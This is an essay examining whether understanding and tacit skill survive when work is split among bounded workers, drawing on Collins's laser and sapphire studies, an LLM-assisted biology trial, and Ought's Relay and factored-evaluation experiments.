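In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. They had different specialties, and many of them would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Each had good reason to trust the others but lacked some of their evidence. Hardwig thought we could say either that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or that the group as a whole knows it.

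The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina reached a similar view after observing laboratories. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), she compared large physics experiments with molecular biology. In physics, the collaboration had taken over much of the individual's role in producing knowledge, while molecular biologists still worked more as individuals.

Hardwig's first description is enough for many purposes. A physicist who reads the paper and has good reason to trust it can use the result in her own calculations. An engineer designing a footbridge can rely on a supplier's figure for the strength of a bolt without testing it herself. Factored cognition needs a lot of this kind of trust and, judging from physics, such trust can support results that no one person could check.

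Understanding seems harder than knowledge to get by trusting someone. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a young child whose parent says that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child now knows why it burned down but doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills, also a philosopher, holds that someone who understands why a thing is so can explain it in her own words and work out what would follow if the reasons were different. Being told the answer doesn't give a person that ability, and on such accounts understanding requires somebody to have it.

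A defender of group understanding could answer that a group has the ability if it reliably gives the right explanations. The 99 physicists could probably explain most of their experiment by asking one another. It is less clear that bounded workers could. Suppose someone asks whether the footbridge's steel bolts would still be a problem inland. The workers can answer easily if whoever splits up the question knows that the worry was corrosion and that sea air makes it worse. If nobody knows this, one worker may look up the bolts' strength and another their price, and both may correctly report finding no problem.

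### A faster wheel without a better theory

People can also improve a thing without understanding why it works. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, using a wheel that ran down a sloping rail. Participants tried to make the wheel go faster by sliding a weight in or out along each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five, where each person received results from the one before, tried to do better, and passed results on to the next.

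In its account of the experiment, the French research agency CNRS explains that the wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its center of mass. The moment of inertia measures how hard it is to make the wheel spin. A weight $m$ at distance $d$ from the axis adds $md^2$ to it, so moving a weight from 5 centimeters out to 10 quadruples its contribution. Weights close to the axis therefore make the wheel faster. The wheel also accelerates more if its center of mass starts higher. These two factors can conflict, because sliding the top weight outward raises the center of mass but also increases the moment of inertia.

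Derex and colleagues measured participants' understanding by asking them to predict how the wheels in each of ten pairs would compare. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in the position of the center of mass. The researchers' main prediction, registered in advance, was that the wheels would get faster from one person to the next while understanding would stay the same, and the results supported both parts. A participant at the end of a chain could have a fast wheel, and know from the clock that it was fast, without understanding why any better than the first participant did.

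In another version, participants could also pass on their theories. Derex and colleagues found that this did not noticeably change how quickly the wheels improved. Most people came up with a simple theory about one obvious feature, and inheriting such a theory narrowed what the next person tried. For instance, someone who reads that the weights should be close to the axis may pull all four in and never find out what happens when the top one is farther out. An explanation in a handoff note that is only partly right can likewise keep its reader from finding the rest.

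Other researchers dispute how far the result extends. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, which examines the method critically, describes a disagreement over whether complex technology can develop without explicit causal understanding. Different versions of the wheel experiment have produced evidence for both sides. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* cites a second study with the same setup in which understanding did help improve the wheels. The paper also suggests that people who can derive a principle from others' attempts may be able to apply it to untried combinations.

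How much understanding matters may also depend on the task. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* attributes participants' success in a basket-making experiment partly to reasoning about causes, since people with no experience had to plan a basket before they had one to improve. The wheel participants already had a working wheel and only had to adjust four weights.

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* raises a different objection, about changing circumstances. It discusses people who prepare manioc, a root crop, by a method handed down over generations, without understanding what various steps are for. The method works as long as nothing else changes. If the usual materials run out, someone who knows the purpose of a step is more likely to find a substitute. Similarly, if the rules change, a chain that has found a fast wheel for one rail may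 have to start much of its search again, while a person who understands both factors could predict some of the effects.

The chains also had something that many research problems lack, a quick and objective score after every attempt. A review of such experiments, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, says that selective copying of successful solutions is all that cumulative improvement needs. A simple calculation shows how powerful this can be. Suppose each attempt is a random guess with a score anywhere from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. If five workers make five attempts each and always keep the best one so far, the expected final score is

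$$100 \times \frac{25}{26} \approx 96$$

although nobody has learned anything about why one guess beats another. If the workers can't see the scores, they have no way to tell which attempt to keep, and the expected score is 50 however many they make.

Wheels take seconds to test, and each small improvement makes them slightly faster. A town can't build 25 footbridges to see which ones corrode, and if each attempt took a year to score, the same search would take 25 years. An unfinished proof may have no meaningful score. Two researchers can disagree about whether an idea has brought them closer to a solution, and settling the disagreement may require the understanding that the wheel chains didn't need.

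## How much practical skill passes through written instructions

Participants in the wheel experiment started from a working wheel, but a scientist who wants to use another laboratory's technique usually starts from a published description. Harry Collins began his work on tacit knowledge by asking how much of a technique people can learn from such descriptions.

### Copying a laser

In the late 1960s, many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by running them at higher pressure. These lasers need electricity to spread evenly through the gas, but in dense gas it tends to form a single arc, like lightning. A Canadian defense laboratory solved this with pulses too short for an arc to form, and announced the device, the TEA laser, in early 1970. Anyone who had already built one could build a simple version in a few days.

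Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique for building the TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. The case suited his purpose because it was easy to tell which laboratories had succeeded.

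Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short magazine note in January 1970, and a more detailed journal article followed in June. Papers citing that article then appeared at a rate of about thirteen a quarter. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or someone moving between them. Scientists also told him of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

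Collins gave an example of what the documents left out in an interview with Physics Today. The laser takes its pulse from a large capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. A circuit diagram shows a line from the capacitor to the top electrode but doesn't show how long the wire should be. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Someone with only the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and use a long wire, and the laser would not work. The reason is that the pulse lasts for a time proportional to

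$$\sqrt{LC}$$

where $C$ is the capacitance and $L$ is the inductance, the circuit's opposition to changes in current. A longer wire has more inductance. If it makes $L$ four times as large, the pulse lasts twice as long, which may give an arc time to form.

The length of the wire would be easy to add to the diagram, but people with working lasers often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of its electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Another British laboratory had a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American one had a working laser that used lengths of aluminum banister rail.

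Some of the failures came more from competition between the laboratories than from the limits of writing. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contains enough to let anyone else do the work. Bounded workers with a shared goal would have no such reason to hold back, so the study exaggerates what they would lose in this respect. Telephone calls also consist only of words, so the study is better evidence against one-way documents than against text in general. However, Collins reports calls and visits together, so it is unclear whether calls alone were ever enough.

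The failures with intermediaries are more worrying for divided work, because many workers in a tree of questions only pass on what others have told them. A person who has never built the laser can repeat the description accurately without knowing whether a longer wire would matter.

By the time Collins wrote, one journal had published an article with unusually full instructions, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to follow them, but first telephoned the article's authors to check that the tolerances were right. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminum.

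### Measuring how long sapphire rings

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a measurement that Western physicists failed to repeat for about twenty years. Physicists who build detectors for gravitational waves want mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck. They measure this by its quality factor,

$$Q = \pi f \tau$$

where $f$ is the frequency of the vibration and $\tau$ is the time it takes to shrink to about 37 percent of its original size. A group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to $4 \times 10^8$ for sapphire. At 40,000 vibrations a second, that makes $\tau$ about 53 minutes. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about $5 \times 10^7$, or less than seven minutes at the same frequency.

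The experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and watch the vibration fade. Energy also escapes through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air, and these losses add up:

$$\frac{1}{Q_{\text{measured}}} = \frac{1}{Q_{\text{crystal}}} + \frac{1}{Q_{\text{thread}}} + \frac{1}{Q_{\text{clamp}}} + \dots$$

This makes trial and error slow. Suppose the crystal's own $Q$ is $4 \times 10^8$, a poor clamp contributes a term with $Q = 5 \times 10^7$, and a badly greased thread contributes one with $Q = 4 \times 10^8$. The measured value is $4 \times 10^7$. Removing the loss in the thread raises it only to $4.4 \times 10^7$, which an experimenter could easily mistake for ordinary variation. Removing the loss in the clamp raises it to $2 \times 10^8$. Someone who doesn't know about the clamp can make a real improvement elsewhere and see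 almost no change in the measured value.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. He and the group didn't measure a high $Q$ in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without measuring a $Q$ above about $2 \times 10^7$. When they emailed him, he checked his laboratory's notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had seen how carefully he worked. He returned in 1999 with another piece, and after 90 hours in the laboratory over a week, they measured a $Q$ above $10^8$. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

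### What the Glasgow group could not get from the book

Collins distinguishes five kinds of unsaid knowledge that people can pick up during such visits:

- Concealed knowledge is what people keep secret or leave out because a journal has no room for it.
- Mismatched salience means that the expert doesn't realize a detail needs mentioning, and the newcomer doesn't know to ask about it.
- Ostensive knowledge is what people can convey only by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel a thing.
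- Unrecognized knowledge is a habit that affects the result without anyone noticing, so a visitor may copy it unawares.
- Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge covers abilities such as forming sentences in one's own language, which people have without knowing how they do it.

He thinks the last kind played no major part here, because both groups shared a scientific background. He later grouped the other four under relational tacit knowledge, which people could in principle make explicit one piece at a time.

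The Glasgow group had hung its crystals on long threads or wires. Checkhov used very short ones, which are less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Russians had published a book with a diagram of a short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a rough sketch. They had also written that it was important to have a film of fat, such as pork fat, between the thread and the crystal. So some of what the Glasgow group needed was in print. Similarly, the documents that Naur's compiler team handed over discussed facilities that the next team failed to use. One extra sentence telling readers to keep the thread as short as possible might have saved the Glasgow group a lot of time.

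The right amount of grease is harder to write down. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method, found that it worked only with some people's skin, and began recording whose grease they had used. One of them could tell by looking at the band of grease on a crystal that there was slightly too little, but could explain this only as a feel that came from experience. Collins doubts that photographs can convey such ostensive knowledge.

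The group's leader said that they learned patience most of all. When several runs gave the same value, they had been inclined to believe it, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days. Collins suggests that scientists should publish how much time and how many runs their measurements take. His sample entry says that a first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new specimen now takes about seven runs. Someone who has failed thirty times can then see that this is normal. A worker given a narrow task could add such a line to a handoff note in a few seconds.

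### Slow or impossible?

A critic can accept all this and still deny that documents are ever strictly insufficient. The people who built the first TEA laser had nobody to copy, and Collins himself says that another laboratory could reinvent it, perhaps without reading the literature. Sapphire is a more direct counterexample, because an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently repeated the Russian result using tungsten wire. The Glasgow group repeated it by working side by side, but that may not have been the only way.

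MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, use historical records and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They argue that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would have been "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. People who started again would have to reinvent some of what earlier designers knew, even if they had the documents. An article in The Independent likewise says that people could rebuild the weapons but would find it much harder than is commonly thought. The uninvention claim is a prediction about a community that still exists, so it is weaker evidence than the failed attempts to build a laser.

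Communities preserve skills partly because older members work alongside younger ones. Bounded workers in a chain don't overlap like this. If one copy of an AI model learns during a project how much grease looks right, that knowledge is lost when the copy stops, unless the copy manages to record it or its developers train later copies on its work.

Even if reinvention is possible, it may take too long to be useful. Suppose an experiment has ten settings with two plausible values each, and it works only when all ten are right. A newcomer who tries one of the 1,024 combinations each day will take nearly a year and a half on average to find the right one. With a note that correctly gives five of the settings, only 32 combinations remain, and the average search takes about two and a half weeks. Instructions that convey only half of what an expert knows can therefore save almost all of the time.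 But if one of the five settings in the note is wrong, all 32 combinations will fail, and the newcomer will have no way of telling which setting is wrong.

Techniques also tend to become easier to pass on over time. Collins notes that as scientists understand a procedure better, they can explain habits that nobody had recognized as important, and may eventually build equipment that replaces much of the skill. This was already starting to happen with the sapphire measurement. But researchers often need a technique while it is still new, before these changes can help much.

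### Novices with a language model

Unlike a journal article, a language model can answer follow-up questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps people with little or no experience do practical work in a biology laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and were given goals but no procedures, and nobody taught them the techniques.

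Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6 percent). So few people finished that we can conclude almost nothing from this difference. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to a language model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. The group with language models did get further through the steps of the tasks, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

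The trial was too small for success rates this low. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the other group would finish. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial has a more basic limitation as a test of whether skill passes through text, because no group had a teacher. Both groups could also watch videos, and both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits Collins's point about demonstration. But 55 percent of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. So novices can learn some supposedly tacit skills from recorded material if they have weeks to practise and as many attempts as they like, but a bounded worker has neither.

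Novices also had trouble getting good answers from the models. On one task they often gave wrong information, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice a mistake or think of the next question. This difficulty is similar to mismatched salience.

One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, says that the result surprised most experts and skilled forecasters. In early 2025, an OpenAI model had outscored 94 percent of specialists on troubleshooting questions in their own fields, which suggested that the effect in the laboratory would be bigger. The co-author also warns that such trials may underestimate what models can do, because many participants are slow to learn how to use them. In this trial, 40 percent of those with language models never uploaded an image. Four new frontier models came out while the trial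 was running, and the co-author would like similar trials about twice a year. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models by early October 2026, so it is unclear how much better a novice with a current model would do.

### From hands to judgment

Most of the problems that people hope to divide among bounded workers don't require manual skills such as greasing a thread. Collins thought in 1974 that his argument applied to theoretical science too, since even algebra depends on unwritten rules, such as that $x$ means the same thing in chalk as in ink. But he had picked experimental physicists because their skill is easier to see, and he admitted that their field probably suited his argument unusually well. In earlier surveys, theoreticians had reported getting little information through informal channels. Collins replied that people may not know where they learned something.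 That is plausible, but he didn't know how to study it directly.

*Types of Knowledge and Their Roles in Technology Transfer* treats skills and judgment as separate kinds of knowledge. This distinction is useful in the sapphire case because the Glasgow group learned both. Applying the right amount of grease is mostly a manual and perceptual skill. Refusing to believe five identical readings and accepting a poorer vacuum on exploratory runs to save an hour are matters of judgment. These judgments look easier to write down than the skill of applying grease. However, a reader who has learned to distrust identical readings still has to decide when to stop adjusting, and Checkhov learned to judge that through years of earlier measurements.

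Some evidence suggests that experimental judgment can work through text. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient by proposing changes, analyzing the results and revising its proposals over several rounds. The model couldn't handle equipment, so whoever carried out the steps supplied the manual skill. But efficiency gives a clear score after every round, and the project didn't test whether GPT-5 could take over a half-finished investigation from someone else's notes.

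An experiment could separate manual skill from judgment by holding one fixed. It would use a technique that one laboratory has mastered and others find difficult. In the first half, newcomers would decide what to try, and the same skilled technician would carry out all their instructions. Some newcomers would get only the laboratory's written records, some could also send written questions to its scientists, and some would spend a week working beside those scientists. In the second half, different newcomers would get the same three kinds of preparation, but they would all carry out the same expert plan themselves.

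If the week in the laboratory helps only in the second half, text conveys the judgment well enough but not the manual skill. If it also helps in the first half, some of the judgment is lost too. Results from the newcomers who can send questions would show how much of either loss comes from having no one to ask.

The technician would have to follow every instruction literally, since a technician trying to help might shorten the wire without mentioning it. A robot or a good simulation would avoid this problem. The experiment would need about 95 newcomers in each of the six groups, or 570 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40 and 60 percent. AI agents could replace the people in the first half if a simulation of the laboratory also replaced the week's visit. That would make the experiment much cheaper and would test the workers that most of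 these proposals are about.

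## What happens when people solve problems in ten-minute shifts

In an experiment called Relay, Ought had each person work on a programming puzzle for ten minutes and then leave it to someone who had never seen it. Because the puzzles require no manual skill, they can isolate how much judgment survives a handoff. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the experiment.

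### Forty puzzles and 103 programmers

Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to play. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. A typical one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are 190,569,291, so listing them by hand is hopeless. Let $p(n,k)$ be the number of ways to write $n$ using numbers no larger than $k$. Each way either doesn't use $k$ or contains a $k$ that one can take away, so

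$$p(n,k) = p(n,k-1) + p(n-k,k)$$

A programmer who finds this equation in the notes can turn it into code within a shift without knowing how anyone came up with it, though thinking of it may take much longer than a shift.

The first player received only the puzzle, and wrote notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, the next player took over the document and the editor. The chain ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could check. Goldhaber and Evans thought one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, and expected the relay to be substantially slower.

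The players started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans warn against comparing the relay's times directly with one person's, because the chains left most puzzles unsolved and would have needed longer to finish them. They conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on such puzzles. The low success rate makes the relay look worse than it was, because the puzzles got an average of only 72 minutes each and 15 of them never had a chain of more than five people. A single person might well have failed to solve some of the puzzles in the same time.

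Goldhaber and Evans describe several chains in more detail:

| Puzzle | Attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Unsolved, but with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Unsolved, with an answer off by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Unsolved, with a bug that nobody found |

The task in Prize Strings is to count the 30-day attendance records with at most one late arrival and no three absences in a row. A program can extend the records by a day using only whether each already has a late arrival and whether it ends in zero, one or two absences. Six running totals can therefore summarize millions of records, much as a subtotal summarizes the weights of five parts. That may be one reason the handoffs did so little harm on this puzzle.

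### Ten pages of notes and one wrong line

One participant wrote that the game felt like returning to a project of their own after a break, when poor notes slow the work down. On some puzzles they could follow the work so far and add to it. On others they found ten pages of notes listing everything people had tried, with no clear next step. A few times they spent the whole shift reading.

Players made the most progress when someone earlier had left a definite next step. One puzzle needed fast code to check whether a number is prime, which anyone who could program could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Players also began labeling their notes and crossing out dead ends so later readers could tell what to skip. On a puzzle called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, some players spent their shifts tidying the document and writing out next steps.

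Tidying didn't help with the bug in Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, neighboring digits differ by one, as in 45656, and the puzzle asks how many step numbers below $10^{40}$ contain all ten digits. The players' code used yes-or-no flags to record whether each digit had appeared. One line wrongly set the flag for a number's first digit to "no", and the error was still there when the last of the 41 players stopped, after nearly seven hours of combined work.

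The consequences are easy to see with ten-digit numbers, of which only 9876543210 qualifies. If the code drops the opening 9, it treats the number as having no 9 and counts zero qualifying numbers instead of one. A player could have run this test in a minute, but only after understanding both the puzzle and how the code tried to solve it. According to the participant's account, finding a bug often requires both. Each player could read the faulty line, but probably none had time to work out what it should have been.

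Ought concluded that it helped to write tests for parts of a problem and to spend some of a shift preparing for the next person's shift. Players usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to make as much progress as possible themselves. A reader later suggested using one shift in every few for editing, and a participant recalled that players had written down the same plan in at least one document.

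### What Relay leaves open

Goldhaber and Evans did not have similar people solve the same puzzles alone for comparison, so they can't say how much the ten-minute limit hurt performance. Some volunteers might have failed even with unlimited time. Most had little practice at working this way, and they could not be confident that strangers had left the code free of bugs. Goldhaber, who led the project, later said that the puzzles, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulty. He wrote of the larger scientific question, "I don't think there's much to conclude".

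Relay was also less restrictive than factored cognition in one way, because every player could see the original puzzle and everything earlier players had written. This access may have caused some of the failures, since a worker who receives one small question has no ten-page document to read. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against long chains of notes than against trees of self-contained questions.

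### Trees of short questions

Ought tested such trees with an app called Mosaic. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations divided problems into subquestions. In all but one session they worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants generally had 90 seconds on each part before moving on.

A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. Sessions lasted an hour, so the groups finished only a few questions. Ought came to think that the 90-second limit made people frantic and that a limit on message length, perhaps 400 characters, would work better. It was confident that the participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that the sessions had not reached the really hard part of factored cognition.

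In March 2019, Ought switched from dividing up work to dividing up the checking of it, which it called factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Any interesting task needed an enormous tree of subtasks, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. If an expert or a trained AI system can already produce good answers, nobody needs to rebuild that ability from small pieces.

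In the first version, a judge had to decide what a music review said about an album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to pass off a wrong one. The judge could ask up to six subquestions, but both experts answered those too, so another judge had to decide whom to believe on each, and so on, forming a tree of questions. After two months, 22 people had completed 195 assignments on one tree of 42 subquestions, and its top question still had no answer. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies as they competed, but they mostly didn't, and Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

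### Judging arguments one step at a time

A simpler version produced numbers. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with quotes, or with smaller claims that each had quotes of their own, and a second expert added quotes on the other side. Different judges each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step did. Ought (2020) analyzed 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, with these results:

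| What the judges saw | True claims that passed | Passed claims that were true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Smaller claims with quotes | 42% | 91% | 69% |

These figures are generous. Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates, and what score a step needed to pass, after seeing the data. The top row shows how much this can raise accuracy, since those judges saw only the claim and were guessing. With other settings, accuracy in the bottom row ranged from 55 to 67 percent. The difference between the last two rows is also too small to show that a second layer helps, and the approach depends most on results improving as layers are added. Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they chose claims that suited two layers.

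The rule that every step must pass also makes true claims more likely to fail as trees grow. Suppose judges accept a sound step 90 percent of the time, independently. A true claim with four steps then passes $0.9^4$, or 66 percent, of the time. With forty steps it passes 1.5 percent of the time, and judges would have to accept sound steps 99 percent of the time to raise that to 67 percent. More judges per step could help, but judges disagreed widely about the same step, and some of that disagreement may not have been random error that averaging would remove.

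Some of the mistakes look like a loss of integrated understanding. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. It was supported by quotes in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review would have known this from scattered details, such as one character being a college graduate, but it was hard to find a short quote that proved it. In another review, a paragraph describing a character's bad week made it clear that the critic admired the film, though no single sentence conveyed much about its quality. Ought expects larger trees to help with such cases. They might, if somebody thinks to ask about the whole paragraph and whoever answers can consider more than one sentence at a time.

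### What a small trial can count against

A supporter of factored cognition can say that this is not very surprising. Ought's thought experiment with two layers of assistants involved about 2,500 hours of thought, while Relay used 48 hours on 40 puzzles. A large tree may produce nothing until most of it is complete, so a trial with a few dozen people would fail even if a tree of millions would succeed.

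That is a fair defense, but it makes failure in such a trial very weak evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose a small trial has a 95 percent chance of failing if the hypothesis is true and a 99 percent chance if it is false. Someone who thought the hypothesis 50 percent likely should lower that to 49 percent after the trial fails. Supporters therefore need to say what else would change their minds, and the best source I can find for an answer is Mosaic itself.

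Mosaic gave some users, called oracles, full background information and unlimited time. They answered the subquestions that everyone agreed were easy to split, so that the other participants could work on the doubtful ones. This lets a few people test the hardest branch of a very large tree of subquestions. If many skilled participants try that branch, receive a correct answer to every smaller question they ask, and still fail, the size of the tree can't explain the failure, because the oracles have stood in for the rest of it. Success would prove less, since real bounded workers might not be able to supply the oracles' answers.

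The slowdown from dividing work can also count against the hypothesis if it grows with the difficulty of the problem. On the SAT questions, division multiplied the time by about twelve. If that factor stayed the same, a problem that takes one person 1,000 hours would take 12,000 hours of divided work, which cheap AI labor could easily supply. But if the factor doubled each time the length of the problem doubled, it would reach 72,000 for a 1,000-hour problem, which is 6,000 times as long as a ten-minute one, and the work would take 72 million hours. A trial with problems of 15, 30 and 60 minutes could begin to show whether the factor grows.

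### Facts that only one person holds

Psychologists have run controlled experiments on the narrower question of whether a group uses a fact that only one member knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of each. When every member read all the information about the candidates, 83 percent of 18 groups chose A.

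In the other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, so that B or C looked better. Together the four members still had every fact, and the researchers had warned them that their descriptions might differ. Only 18 percent of these 38 groups chose A, fewer than if they had picked at random. After discussion, the share of members who preferred A fell from 25 to 20 percent in one version and from 21 to 17 percent in the other.

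Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each person who knows a fact has a chance $q$ of mentioning it, and $m$ people know it, the chance that it comes up is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

With $q = 0.3$, a fact known to all four members comes up 76 percent of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30 percent of the time. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to recall and argue for whatever supports the candidate they already prefer. After the discussion, members of these groups remembered more of the winner's good points, which most members had already known.

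Later studies found the same problem. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when everyone had all of them, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of that time on facts everyone knew, but didn't necessarily make better decisions. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave each fact a clear rating and paid people for choosing the best candidate, but their groups still did worse than guessing.

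*Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook fewer facts when they believe a problem has a demonstrably correct answer, as Project Euler's puzzles do. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit in a mystery when everyone had all the clues. When the clues were scattered among members, groups containing people who knew one another did better. The strangers tended to combine their opinions, while the other groups pooled what they knew. This fits Ought's decision to replace Relay's large pool of strangers with small teams.

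Bounded workers could avoid some of these difficulties. They don't have to defend a favorite candidate, and a form can require each of them to list every fact they found. But somebody eventually has to shorten the lists. If three workers praise the footbridge's light deck and only one mentions that the bolts are steel, a hurried summarizer is likely to leave out the bolts.

### A trial that would decide more

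A better version of Relay would begin by timing people who solve each puzzle alone. It could use 90 puzzles, 30 each with typical solo times of about 15, 30 and 60 minutes. Half would split into independent parts, like Prize Strings, and half would require noticing a connection between two distant parts.

Three attempts would then start on each puzzle. One person would work without interruption, another would work in ten-minute shifts on separate days with their own notes, and a chain of practiced teammates would take one shift each. All three attempts would stop after five times the typical solo time, which gives the longest chains 30 shifts. The chains would need at most about 260 hours of work in total, a little over five times what Relay used. If, of the 90 puzzles, 20 percent were solved by the uninterrupted person but not the chain, and 5 percent by the chain but not that person, the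 trial would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Relay included only chains, with nobody working alone on the same puzzles for comparison. If people who return to their own notes do nearly as well as people who never stop, interruptions aren't the main problem. If the chains did worse than the people who returned to their own notes, the difference would come from what those people remembered but had not written down. If the chains did worse only on puzzles with distant connections, that would suggest that what they lacked was a grasp of the whole puzzle. If that gap grew steadily from the 15-minute puzzles to the 60-minute ones, supporters of very large trees would have to explain why it should stop growing.

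## Whether research breakthroughs came from single minds or divided work

Relay's players spent at most about seven hours on any puzzle, while researchers may spend years on a problem, so the history of research is a better test of the view that a breakthrough needs one mind holding the whole problem. This view could mean that the idea has to come to one person, or only that somebody has to be able to grasp the whole result once it exists, however many people found it. If neither is true, a group could produce a sound result that nobody ever grasps as a whole, and factored cognition often seems to require this.

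Andrew Wiles did most of the last large step in proving Fermat's Last Theorem alone, but he built on decades of other people's work. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) recounts that he worked on the proof in an attic. He announced it in 1993, and other experts soon believed it because its main ideas made sense to them, long before anyone could check the details. The details contained a serious gap, which Wiles repaired with a former student, Richard Taylor.

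### Minutes in conversation, days on paper

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston (1994) writes that a mathematician can often explain a new proof to a colleague in the same subfield in minutes, and to an audience from that subfield in an hour's talk. The written version takes 15 or 20 pages, and members of the subfield need hours or even days to read it. In conversation, people draw, gesture and make sound effects, and the listener can ask about whatever is unclear. A writer has to translate all this into symbols and logic, and the reader has to translate it back.

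Readers who know the field can skip much of that work. Thurston looks over a page of equations for the idea behind it, and often feels that he could write out the details more easily than he could follow the author's. He compares this to plugging in a new toaster without reading its 16-page manual. Readers from outside the field can't do this. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain parts of one proof to the topologists in two minutes, but the analysts would have needed an hour's lecture. Other parts were easy for the analysts and hard for the topologists, and nobody present could have taken in some parts within an hour. A short note may therefore not be enough for any reader when the idea is really new.

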